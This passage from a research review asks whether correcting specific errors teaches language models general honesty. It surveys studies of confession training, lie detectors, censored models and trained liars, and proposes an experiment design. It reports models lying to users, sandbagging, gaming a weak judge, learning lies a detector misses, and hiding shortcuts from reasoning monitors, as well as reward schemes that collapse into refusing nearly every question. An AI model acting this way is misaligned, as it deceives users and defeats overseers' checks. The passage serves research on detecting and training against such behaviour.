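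The researchers' most useful result for anyone who corrects models comes from a test that separated honesty from accuracy. They picked extremely hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, and assumed that the model believed that answer. When they trained the model to call its wrong answer false, which was correct but contradicted its presumed belief, most of the transfer disappeared. When they instead trained it to call its wrong answer true and the right answer false, much of the transfer came back, even though the model was learning to make factually wrong statements.

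An accurate correction can therefore teach little honesty, as it would if the model sincerely believed that Hallam and Reyes published their article. The same correction satisfies Marks's condition if the model knew it had no source. Annotators who mark errors in a model's own answers know that something was wrong with them, but usually not whether the model was lying.

### Models trained to lie

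In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, in which Rowan Wang and colleagues, including Marks, tested self-report training on models that had strong reasons to lie. In some training conversations, the system prompt contains harmful instructions, such as to tell drivers that grinding brakes are normal, and the model discloses these instructions when the user asks about deceptive goals. In others, the model misleads the user as instructed and then admits it.

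They then tested honesty in five settings unlike the honesty training. Three of these used models that had been trained to lie about something specific, unrelated to the conversations in the honesty training. On average, dishonest replies fell from 73 to 48 per cent, a reduction of about a third. This effect is smaller than the one with secret objectives, but it may be better evidence of general honesty, because much of the dishonesty had been trained into the weights rather than ordered in the prompt.

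It is hard to know whether models of this kind are lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may have come to believe the new claim, or may repeat it out of habit. Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models trained for such research in *Did you lie?* and found, for most of them, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The developers had usually checked that a model showed the intended behaviour, but not that it consistently believed something contrary to what it said. *Did you lie?* also introduces 13 models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. Repeating the self-report training on those models would show whether the training reduces lies or only undoes a habit.

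*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks what a model knows before testing whether it deceives. The model plays a customer-service agent in one of eight fields, such as airline refunds or debt collection. The researchers first ask it a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund, and score only the cases in which it answers correctly. They then give the model a private business goal that favours refusing the refund, but don't instruct it to lie.

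Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced lying on this benchmark, while fine-tuning that rewarded good results for the business did not clearly increase it. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, bad examples had the larger effect. The benchmark result is evidence about only one kind of lie, though, and a model that has stopped denying refunds may still invent references or exaggerate its progress.

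### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies honesty in models that Chinese developers trained to avoid or distort certain political subjects, rather than in models that researchers made dishonest for an experiment. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the information and had learned to suppress it.

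The test had 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. The researchers took the facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on conversations about unrelated subjects, in which the user asks whether the previous answer was fully honest and unbiased and the model replies truthfully. Some of the previous answers were deceptive.

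The researchers sampled ten answers to every question and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, revealed 26 per cent of the facts before training and 73 per cent afterwards. The larger model improved less. The training conversations did not mention the sensitive subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the models' earlier training.

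This result may not show honesty spreading to a very different kind of falsehood, because models also became more truthful when Casademunt and colleagues trained them on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers with no particular connection to honesty. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning might undo some of the censorship, or that ordinary answers might encourage honesty. The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek's model rewrote the answers to the same Alpaca questions, so further training alone is not enough. The source of the answers matters, but the experiment does not show why.

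Training on honest admissions did better than training on Alpaca, and the difference between them is a fairer estimate of what the honesty data added than the full rise from 26 to 73 per cent. That rise reflects completeness as well as honesty, because a model that writes longer answers can mention more facts. The researchers also chose the training set and its settings by how well they worked on ten other questions about the same sensitive subjects, so although the 90 test questions were new, the method was tuned to uncover this kind of secret.

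### False answers that are not lies

David Africa and Jacob Pfau tested whether training on false answers spreads dishonesty, just as training on honest answers might spread honesty. They asked Qwen2.5-32B to read 400 blog posts and argue for its best guess at each author's gender. It was wrong 29 per cent of the time. They trained one copy of the model on its right guesses and another on its wrong ones. For a stricter comparison, they trained two more copies on identical reasoning about 284 posts the model had guessed correctly, but reversed the final answers for one copy.

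They tested all four on the censored subjects, using the same 90 questions as Casademunt and colleagues. All four used the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. It made no difference whether the models had learned from true or false answers, and the same thing happened with a second model, Gemma 3 27B. A researcher who had trained only on the true guesses could easily have concluded from the 14-point improvement that learning to tell the truth about bloggers makes a model more truthful about politics.

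Wrong guesses are mostly failures of accuracy, so perhaps we shouldn't expect them to affect honesty. Africa and Pfau therefore looked for false answers that conflicted with something the model knew. They selected 34 persuasive ones, and a probe of the model's internal activity identified the correct gender in 74 per cent of them. Training on these answers was the only condition that pushed the model towards the government's framing, and it did so only slightly. The model's score on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, did not change. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect either.

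The result is a reason not to treat every false statement as an example of dishonesty. It is weaker evidence that the effects of training on real lies don't spread, because 34 examples are few and a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. By contrast, small doses of bad advice made Hu and colleagues' models less honest without systematically reducing their abilities, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain that effect. One difference may be that a wrong guess about a blogger, unlike harmful medical advice, doesn't suggest a malicious speaker.

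### Recognising a lie and not telling one

The strongest evidence of narrow learning comes from attempts to teach models to recognise their own lies. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The models denied abilities they had, agreed with users despite having stated different beliefs, contradicted facts under pressure, and gave false accounts of how they reached an answer.

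The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a conversation and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. Their measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. If $s$ is the score, then

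$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{truth}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{truth}})$$

Suppose a detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two truthful answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each lie with each truthful answer makes six pairs, and the lie has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks lies above truthful answers, without requiring a cutoff score for what counts as a lie.

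The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking an untrained model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. A detector trained on one kind of false modesty, in which models deny being able to draw with text characters, worked well on another, in which they deliberately play chess badly. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

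Training the detectors on more kinds of lie did not help. In Anthropic's training on ethical dilemmas, however, more variety consistently improved results, even when the only added variety was descriptions of tools that the model never used.

Hopkins and colleagues give three possible reasons for the failure:

- A model may have no access to the cause of its answer. If a star beside one option led it to choose that option, and it then explained the choice by the content of the question, it may have no way of knowing that the star mattered. Training cannot teach it to report something it cannot detect.
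- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure may change its answer because of how the user phrased the question, without anything like an intention to mislead.
- Context may change what a model believes, the problem that Smith and colleagues raised about MASK. A detector trained on such cases would learn to spot the change of role.

The labels were uncertain, and a detector cannot learn a general concept of lying from examples that do not share one. After the first round of labelling, the researchers had GPT-5 review each candidate lie with full information. About a quarter of the labels changed, including nearly half of those for some forms of sycophancy.

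Telling the truth and recognising lies are different skills, and a model can have either without the other. The censored Qwen3 models gave false answers, but when asked to judge those answers as if another model had written them, they did almost as well as an uncensored model. Fine-tuning for honesty made the censored models much more truthful, but it improved lie detection only slightly in one and not at all in the other. The failure of lie detectors to generalise is therefore weak evidence that training against lying would also fail to generalise.

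The Gemma result bears on whether a model treats different lies as one kind of act. If Gemma had represented all lies alike, a detector trained on some kinds should have recognised the rest. But Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. The detector's narrowness may therefore be specific to smaller models or come from fine-tuning on one-letter answers, and stronger models may already have a fairly general concept of lying.

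### OpenAI's confession training

Self-report training usually changes how the assistant behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that keeps the report separate from the answer. After the model has answered the user, a system message prompts it to confess. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then confesses keeps the reward for cheating and is also rewarded for confessing.

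OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations that differed from the training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to almost 9 per cent of its misbehaviour.

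In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to get more reward than dishonest ones, even when the judge is imperfect. If a model can solve a programming problem 10 per cent of the time but can fool the scoring with a trick 50 per cent of the time, the trick gets more reward. In the confession, the model could deny the trick and again succeed half the time. But it can easily show how the trick worked, so an honest confession may convince the judge much more often, and would then get more reward than a denial.

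An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write letters in which each sentence had a set number of words. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. Its main answers increasingly deceived the judge, but its confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate until they reported almost every failure.

Marks doubted that confession training made models more honest. OpenAI had used ordinary training tasks that gave the model no reason to lie in a confession, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without confession training. By his condition, there was little dishonesty to correct. He first suggested that the model had learned the judge's preferences. Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI replied that the tests used a different judge from the one in training, and that it checked whether the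 confession mentioned a particular act, such as deliberately getting questions wrong. Marks then dropped that explanation and suggested instead that training had made the confessions more thorough.

Wu's team later checked the model from before confession training and found no case of deliberate omission, just as they had found none after training. This favours Marks's interpretation, because a model that never hid anything deliberately cannot have improved by hiding less. Wu accepted that thoroughness might explain the gain but would not rule out that honesty had improved too.

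The two sides also disagreed about the weak-judge experiment. Wu argued that it met Marks's condition, since the model had learned to deceive without anyone training it to lie. Marks wanted to see the same run without confession training, but OpenAI had not done one. Barak expected that confessions would not improve without that training. Marks thought they might, because in unpublished work on coding he had seen no sign that models that learn to cheat become more likely to hide it when asked.

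A later analysis by Barak and colleagues, using a somewhat improved version of the training, fits the idea of thoroughness quite well. Training changed the model's confessions little when it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it said plainly that it had failed, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which gives the model a reason to do badly because a high score would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, though the motive is what a developer would most want to know.

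Whether the model has become more honest or only checks its work more carefully may not matter much to users. Someone who asked for ten checks is better off in either case if the model reports that it did only six. The difference matters for transfer, because a habit of checking will not help when a model has the correct information and an incentive to hide it.

### Honest reports beside unchanged answers

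OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Other methods completely separate reporting bad behaviour from producing it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an "honest persona" that reviews the main model's answers. The persona is a small set of additional weights that the developer switches off while the main model is writing, so training it cannot change those answers. *Split Personality Training* reports that the persona detected exploits with 96 per cent accuracy in a model trained to hide that it exploited its reward system. Without the persona training, the same model did not confess when given the same prompts.

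*Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses extra weights in a similar way. Researchers make many copies of a model, each with a known habit, such as answering math questions correctly only when given a password. They then train one set of weights that makes every copy describe its own habit, and test it on copies left out of training. Anthropic reports that the method also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

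Rowan Wang and colleagues also tried to separate honest reporting from the model's ordinary answers, by training it to tell the truth inside a specially marked section of its reply. They gave the section its own style, and even trained the ordinary assistant to lie in answer to the same questions. None of this worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it to use the marked section. When the assistant lied about something, it tended to repeat the lie in the marked section, so a developer may not be able to trust that section without also correcting dishonesty in the main answers.

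### How far each experiment reached

These experiments show how far the effects of honesty training can spread, but not what training on corrected citations would achieve, because none of them trained a model on an annotator's corrections of marked spans. The table places them on the four steps of transfer: the same item, a new item of the same type, a different type of failure, and a different type of failure under pressure to lie. Earlier training to lie or to censor counts as pressure.

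| Study | Training | Test | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Simpler settings that a model could exploit | Hacking its own reward system | 3, but for bad behaviour |
| Li, Phuong and Tan | Admitting wrong answers to school questions | Admitting secret objectives despite orders to hide them | 4 for admissions; no change in the deception itself |
| Rowan Wang and colleagues | Disclosing deceptive instructions and admitting to misleading users | Five other settings, including models trained to lie | 4 in part; honesty rose from 27% to 52% |
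| Casademunt and colleagues | Admitting to deceptive answers | Questions on censored subjects | 4 in part; ordinary chat data also helped |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* | Honest customer service | Lies to customers under a business incentive | 2 |
| Africa and Pfau | True or false guesses about bloggers | Censored subjects, lies under pressure and other tests | None that depended on whether the guesses were true |
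| Hopkins and colleagues | Recognising some types of lie | Recognising other types | 2 for detection; little at 3 |
| OpenAI | Confessing to broken instructions | Confessing to other misbehaviour | 3 for fuller reports; a gain in honesty is unproven |
| *Split Personality Training* | A separate persona that reviews answers | Exploits that a model was trained to hide | 4 for reports; main answers cannot change |
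| *Introspection Adapters* | Describing known habits of some models | Describing the habits of other models | At least 2 for reports |

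## Fewer errors through avoidance or concealment

A developer may count fewer false statements after training even if the model has not become more honest. The model may be declining to answer more often, as a student can lower her error count by not attempting difficult sentences. It may also still be making false statements that the people or programs checking it fail to notice.

### Simpler sentences

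Truscott counted avoidance among the harms of correction. His most direct evidence was Sheppard's 1992 experiment, in which students who received coded corrections used significantly fewer subordinate clauses by the end, while students who received comments on content showed no significant change. Sheppard thought the corrected students had simplified their writing for fear of making mistakes. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of subordinate clauses, so correction may not have caused the drop.

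In Semke's experiment, the students who had to correct their own marked errors wrote less fluently than any other group. This is also consistent with avoidance, but it could be because students who spend time on corrections have less time to practise writing.

Other studies give Truscott little support. Valizadeh (2022), in *The Effect of Comprehensive Written Corrective Feedback*, reviews the few that measured complexity. Chandler (2003) found no effect on complexity, but used overall ratings that could have missed changes in sentence structure. Fazilatfar and colleagues (2014) found that comprehensive correction made advanced Iranian learners' sentences and vocabulary more complex. The pupils in the Dutch schools did not simplify their writing.

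Valizadeh's own experiment followed 90 Turkish university students who wrote an essay every week for five weeks. One group received direct corrections, another received explanations, and a third received feedback only on content, spelling and organisation. Software calculated ten measures of complexity. The students who received direct corrections wrote more clauses per sentence than either other group, and those who received explanations did not differ from the third group. Neither kind of correction made students write more simply.

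The experiment could not show whether correction makes students write less, because the essays had a minimum length and nearly all were 250 to 270 words long. General measures of complexity can also miss when students avoid one form, because a student who is unsure of the present perfect can leave it out and still write long sentences with several clauses.

Suppose the student who wrote "Last summer I visit my aunt" uses 20 past-tense verbs in her first text and gets 12 right. In her next text she mostly describes her aunt's house in the present tense and uses only six past-tense verbs, five of them correctly. Her errors fall from eight to one, and her accuracy rises from 60 to 83 per cent. She may have learned something, but she may equally have kept to the verbs she was sure of. A researcher who also counted her attempts would at least see that the two texts are hard to compare.

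### Hedging and refusal

Declining to answer is the easiest way for a model to avoid errors. An example is a model that denies having a source whenever a user asks about research.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed an early way to measure the difference. They ask a model the same questions before and after training and divide the questions into those it first answered correctly, which they treat as known, and the rest. Let $C$, $W$ and $D$ be the numbers of questions that the trained model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, with the subscript $k$ for known questions and $u$ for the others. The two scores are

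$$\text{prudence} = \frac{D_u}{D_u + W_u} \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{D_k}{C_k + W_k + D_k}$$

Prudence is the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it declines, excluding any it has newly learned to answer. Over-conservativeness is the share of known questions that the model now declines. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

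The table shows three ways that training on corrections might change a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Declines half of all questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Declines every question | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
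| Declines only questions it would get wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0% | 75% |

A count of wrong answers would show the same improvement for a model that declines questions at random as for one that declines only questions it doesn't know the answer to. The honesty score distinguishes the two. If a model declines a share $r$ of all questions regardless of what it knows, its prudence and over-conservativeness both equal $r$, and its honesty score stays at 50 per cent.

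Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on 8,000 trivia questions. For each question, they sampled ten answers to estimate what the model knew, then corrected the wrong ones in several ways. They tested the model on other trivia questions.

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Supply the right answer to unknown questions | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
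| Admit ignorance if all ten attempts failed | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with confidence expressed in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Replace every wrong attempt with an admission | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The last method has the best honesty score, but part of its advantage comes from answering less. The published percentages suggest that, per hundred questions, it led the model to decline roughly four more known questions and avoid about two more wrong answers than the method that expressed confidence in words. The score still rose because it gives equal weight to the share of known questions answered and the share of unknown questions declined, although the test contained almost three times as many known questions as unknown ones.

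The standard admission in this training, that the model was "not able to provide an answer", is also false when the model knows the answer. The scoring uses correct answers as the measure of knowledge, so it can't distinguish a sincere false belief from an invented answer. Yang and colleagues assumed that invention was more likely for general trivia.

The lesson carried over to new material, which is the second step of transfer and is close to the nap example. The original model declined none of 1,000 questions about scientific papers too recent for it to know. After training in which every wrong attempt was replaced by an admission that it didn't know, the model declined 86 per cent of them, but it also declined 9 per cent of a set of very easy questions.

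Training the model on correct answers did not teach it to decline questions it couldn't answer, and it lowered accuracy on the easy questions from 100 to 88 per cent. The model was very unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of the training questions, and Yang and colleagues suggested that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. This is another reason for an annotator not to replace Hallam and Reyes with a real article that the model doesn't know.

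### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Developers have since tried to teach the same restraint through reinforcement learning, by giving a model a reward for each kind of answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth more than declining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

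*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses this threshold to train models for different levels of risk. With $\lambda$ at 1, a model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With $\lambda$ at 3, it should answer only if it is at least 75 per cent sure.

A model can learn to decline questions before it learns which ones it can answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer often led models to decline every question. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so training reinforces the refusals. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, the models became more accurate but stopped admitting ignorance.

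*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found an even sharper collapse into refusal in models that search for information before answering. When reinforcement learning started from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led the models to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples, a larger reward for refusing made the answers they did give more reliable, but they answered far fewer questions correctly overall. Fine-tuning alone produced too few refusals, with the rate staying at around 10 to 13 per cent.

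The trade-off is not always this severe. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the model's several attempts at the same question to gauge its confidence, and adjusted the reward accordingly. Their method kept accuracy at its original level and was better at declining the right questions in five of six categories, but it beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

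### Lies that the detector missed

Training can reward a model for a false statement that an annotator overlooks, and so can encourage concealment. This has no close parallel in the classroom, where a student gains nothing when her teacher misses a wrong verb.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains facts given to an assistant, a user's question, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer denies that anything has. Missing knowledge cannot explain a false answer, because the facts are in the prompt.

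The researchers trained a simple lie detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5 per cent of the examples. They then simulated annotators for whom an undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. These values made the annotators choose an undetected lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time.

Finally, they trained models on these preferences with either GRPO or DPO, which learns from fixed preference pairs. GPT-4o labelled the trained models' answers to new questions as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91 per cent of the time. Three of the resulting models show how much the outcomes varied.

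| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. The models then deceived in more than 85 per cent of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that the rate never exceeded 65 per cent.

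From the rewards alone, one would expect less lying. If a detector catches a share $h$ of lies, an average lie scores $2(1-h) - h$, or $2 - 3h$, so a lie scores higher than the truth only when $h$ is below a third. At a detection rate of 57 per cent, an average lie would score 0.29 points, compared with 1 for a truthful answer. The GRPO model lied anyway because it had tried many answers during training and learned to favour lies that the detector missed. DPO gave models much less opportunity to do this, since they learned from answers that somebody else had written.

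The third influence was a penalty for drifting from the original model. GRPO maximises

$$R - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 lowered deception from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25. With one that caught about 91 per cent, the penalty made much less difference. It helped because the original model was already fairly honest, so it would be less useful to a developer whose model lies from the start.

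Cundy and Gleave used one set of conversations, simulated annotators and fairly small models. They doubted that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, and thought that larger models might learn from fewer missed lies. The test questions also resembled the training questions, so even the honest models reached only the second step of transfer.

People who mark spans also miss errors. If annotators catch clumsy inventions but prefer answers that contain convincing ones, their preferences have the same structure as those in this experiment. Training once on fixed pairs of original and corrected answers resembles the safer DPO condition. Training over many rounds, with the model writing new answers and being rewarded for those annotators approve, would be closer to GRPO.

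### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Google found a different kind of concealment by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

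According to the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, those the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80. A search of the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

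In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from only two runs. The result doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything, since training may just have made certain words less likely. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

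An annotator could cause the same problem by marking the wrong span. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, "I have run six checks but will report ten," and then reports ten. If the annotator marks that sentence, training may remove the admission and leave the false report. Marking the report instead targets the statement that misleads the user.

### Measuring all three

To distinguish honesty from avoidance and concealment, a researcher needs at least three measurements from the same tasks before and after training.

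| Change in the model | Falsehoods found by the check used in training | Known questions that it still answers | Falsehoods found by comparing answers with an independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| More honest | Fewer | As many | Fewer |
| Avoids answering | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Conceals falsehoods | Fewer | As many | As many, or more |

A log of the checks is the independent record for the model's report on the program. If the log shows six checks and the model reports six, the report is honest. If the model declines to give a number, it is avoiding the question. If it reports ten and its reviewer notices nothing, the falsehood can be found only by checking the log. A library catalogue can serve the same purpose for citations, and the facts in the prompt do so for Cundy and Gleave's conversations.

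Researchers also need neutral questions about the same facts, like those in MASK, to separate honesty from accuracy. They should report results separately for each failure type because a model can combine the three changes, for example by admitting ignorance about citations more often while hiding unfinished work.

Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring that isn't used to label the training data. Their detector could still have caught many of the lies with a lower threshold, though with more false alarms. But a second detector built from the same examples may miss the same lies as the first. A new set of test questions has a similar weakness if it closely resembles the training examples, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on dilemmas like those in their test.

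## Experiments that would separate general honesty from narrow fixes

To test whether correcting specific errors teaches general honesty, researchers would correct marked spans of one failure type, test the model on other types, and repeat the training with direct, indirect and explained corrections. Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no such study, but one may exist because the searches covered forums and laboratories' own pages only lightly. Li and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to admit secret objectives by training it on school questions. They describe the effect of training data on how honesty generalizes as "mostly an open question".

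### The closest existing studies

CH-Wang and colleagues trained a model on repairs to marked spans, but evaluated it only by asking judges which answers they preferred. The researchers suggest a follow-up in which annotators highlight spans without giving reasons, so that the model has to infer what is wrong. Running this alongside the original procedure would compare correction with and without explanations, but the model would still need to be tested on types of failure other than those corrected in training.

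In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) used small language models as stand-ins for children. They trained the models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them according to how parents tend to react to what a child says. The most useful reaction to reward was one that reused the structure of the child's sentence, as when a child says "I eat" and the parent answers "Mommy eats too". This made the models' sentences 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to be grammatical. Rewarding requests for clarification added 3 to 5 points, while rewarding warmth or staying on the child's topic made grammar worse.

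None of these rewards reliably helped on a second test, in which a model has to give the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair the higher probability. The models wrote more grammatically but did not show a broader knowledge of grammar. An idealised reward that targeted grammatical errors directly improved both the writing and the scores on the second test, so that test could detect learning. An honesty experiment needs a similar check, such as one model trained on corrections of every failure type. If even that model does not improve, the problem is in the tests or the training.

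*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a small experiment on correcting errors in mathematics. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each wrong solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it, and a teacher model given the correct solution wrote the correction. Training on these corrections made the trained models assign higher probability to unseen corrections but did not reliably improve their accuracy. The test had only 20 to 25 questions, and the models already solved 86 to 92 per cent of them, so a real gain would have been hard to detect. Even so, a researcher should measure a model's answers rather than its loss on unseen corrections, and should choose failures that are common enough for a reduction to be detectable.

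### Six failure types

The design below uses six failure types, each with an independent record of the truth.

| Failure type | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The model cites Hallam and Reyes. | A library catalogue |
| Overstated work | It completes six checks and reports ten. | A log of the checks |
| Flattering reversal | It praises a weak argument after the user claims to have written it. | Its verdict when nobody claims the argument |
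| Denied ability | It says that it cannot read Danish. | Its score on Danish texts |
| False account of reasoning | It chooses an answer because a note in the prompt favours it, then credits the evidence. | Its answer without the note |
| Factual lie under pressure | It gives a client a false poverty rate because its instructions call for one. | Its answer to a neutral question, and the official figure |

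Each type also needs cases in which the innocent explanation is true. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers planted a cue in a prompt, asked the model why it had answered as it did, and checked whether it named the cue. They also asked Claude Opus why other models had answered as they did. When the cue was a user's opinion, Opus always said the opinion had influenced the answer, even when it hadn't, and so scored exactly at chance. A corrected model could likewise learn to confess every time, and it would get full marks on a test made up only of real failures.

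### Correcting one type, then several

In the first stage, the researcher fine-tunes each copy of a model on 600 corrections of a single failure type, then tests it on all six types. With three forms of correction for each type, this takes 18 copies. In the second stage, which takes another 18, the researcher trains each copy on five types, with 120 corrections of each, and holds out the sixth for testing. The total stays at 600 so that a copy trained on more types does not also get more training.

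The second stage should prevent a model from learning only the rule "be careful with references", as it might in the first stage, because that rule does not fit a corrected progress report. Improvement on the sixth type would therefore be better evidence of general honesty than any result from the first stage. It would also be more relevant to developers, who can correct many types of failure but cannot foresee them all.

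Researchers can easily test for gains in new writing, as Truscott demands, by writing prompts with new subjects and formats. Model size also matters. In *Would this change your answer?*, a model with 397 billion parameters became better at naming planted cues after training on a related task, but one with 8 billion did not. Corrections that fail to generalize in a small model might therefore still generalize in a large one.

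### Equal amounts of text

Corrections with explanations are longer than direct ones, and the extra words may help regardless of their meaning. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a model to rate how natural conversations sounded, with or without an explanation after each rating. Across seven test sets, explanations reduced the average squared error from 0.0179 to 0.0124. Words drawn at random from the explanations reduced it to 0.0160, about a third of the benefit. Random dictionary words helped much less consistently.

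The direct and indirect corrections therefore need a filler sentence that matches the reason in length and shares some of its vocabulary.

| Form | What the annotator provides | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A replacement for the span | "I cannot name a study that I am sure of. Anyone who looked up references on naps would find many." |
| Indirect | A highlight | The model's own repair, with the same filler sentence |
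| Explained | A replacement and a reason | "I cannot name a study that I am sure of. A made-up reference would mislead anyone who looked it up." |

It may also matter who writes the training text. When Casademunt and colleagues trained censored Chinese models to be honest, the training data generally worked better when the models had written it themselves. In the indirect condition, the model always writes its own repair. To avoid giving that condition an advantage, the model should also reword the annotator's text in the other two conditions, and someone should check that the meaning hasn't changed.

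Some indirect corrections will fail because the model replaces one invented study with another. The researcher can drop those prompts from all three conditions and report how many were dropped. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to errors the model can repair, where direct correction adds the least.

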